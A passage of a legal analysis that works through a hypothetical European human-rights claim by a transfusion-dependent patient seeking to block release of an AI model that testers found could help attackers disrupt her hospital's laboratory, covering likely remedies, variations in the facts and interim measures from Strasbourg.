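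She has asked the court to block Model A, but the court would probably grant less. The ministry could warn the hospital, have the software repaired or disconnected from the internet, and arrange for another laboratory to process urgent samples. It could also ask the developer to fix the safeguards and send the report to the European Commission. These steps are cheap and, unlike a national block, would protect her from attackers abroad. The court might well order the ministry to take some of them, because the ministry has taken none. The court would have good reason to consider a block only if nobody could repair the software by 1 June and the developer refused to wait.

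Small changes in the facts would alter her chances considerably.

| If instead | Effect on Marta's claim |
|---|---|
| The testers had switched the safeguards off | Much weaker, because the report would not show what the public could do |
| She were healthy and lived next to the hospital | She would probably fail on victim status |
| Attackers had used a preview of Model A to shut down another hospital's laboratory | The danger would be much easier to call immediate |
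| A company in her own country were about to publish Model A's weights | A stronger case for blocking release, because the state could stop an irreversible step |
| A campaign group sued without her authority | Strasbourg would almost certainly reject it |

If the national courts refused to help, Marta could ask the Strasbourg court for an interim measure before 1 June. The Court would be very unlikely to tell her government to block Model A. It might tell the government to make sure she could still get her transfusions if the laboratory failed, since a long interruption could kill her. Even that order would be uncertain without evidence of a planned attack.

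Suppose the developer releases Model A, nobody attacks the hospital, and Marta survives. Like the residents of Campania, she could still pursue her complaint that the ministry left her in danger. The developer would probably have retired Model A by the time the Court decided her complaint.
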